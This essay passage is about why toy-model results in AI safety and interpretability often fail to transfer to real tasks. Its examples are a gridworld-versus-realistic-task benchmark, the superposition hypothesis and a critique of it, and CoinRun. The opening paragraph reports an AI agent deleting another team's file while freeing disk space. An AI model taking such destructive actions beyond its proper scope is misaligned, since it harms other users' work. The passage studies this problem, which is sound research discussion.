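Gray Swan's agent deleted another team's file, which is the kind of side effect these penalties were meant to prevent. But its task was to free up space, so it had to delete something, and a penalty on irreversible changes would have discouraged the necessary deletions as well as the harmful one. To choose correctly, the agent needed information about who was using each file. "Doing nothing" is also harder to define on a shared computer, where other people keep changing things while the agent waits.

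So the gridworld revealed a real problem, but the remedy depended on features that the real task lacked. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* pairs five gridworlds with realistic tasks, such as moving a database or reviewing documents for compliance, that raise the same safety problems. This design could expose such differences between toy and real tasks earlier.

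Explanations can fail to carry over too. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, which they called superposition. For example, a network with only two dimensions could represent five concepts as the corners of a pentagon, as long as the concepts rarely appeared together. Superposition became the leading explanation for why single neurons in larger networks seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

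Nick Cammarata now disputes that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that superposition was the wrong account of InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the early evidence, and that flaws in the network's design overloaded its later layers, while weak research tools made them look more muddled than they were. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with model size and training data unchanged, people can easily interpret at least 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata calls his explanation a working hypothesis. If he is right, the tiny networks still showed that superposition can happen, but it was a mistake to assume that it was the cause in the larger network.

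Failures like these are harder to find than successes, because few researchers publish a paper to report that their gridworld method didn't work anywhere else. People still cite CoinRun because researchers later found something similar in language models. The famous cases therefore make toy results look more dependable than they are.
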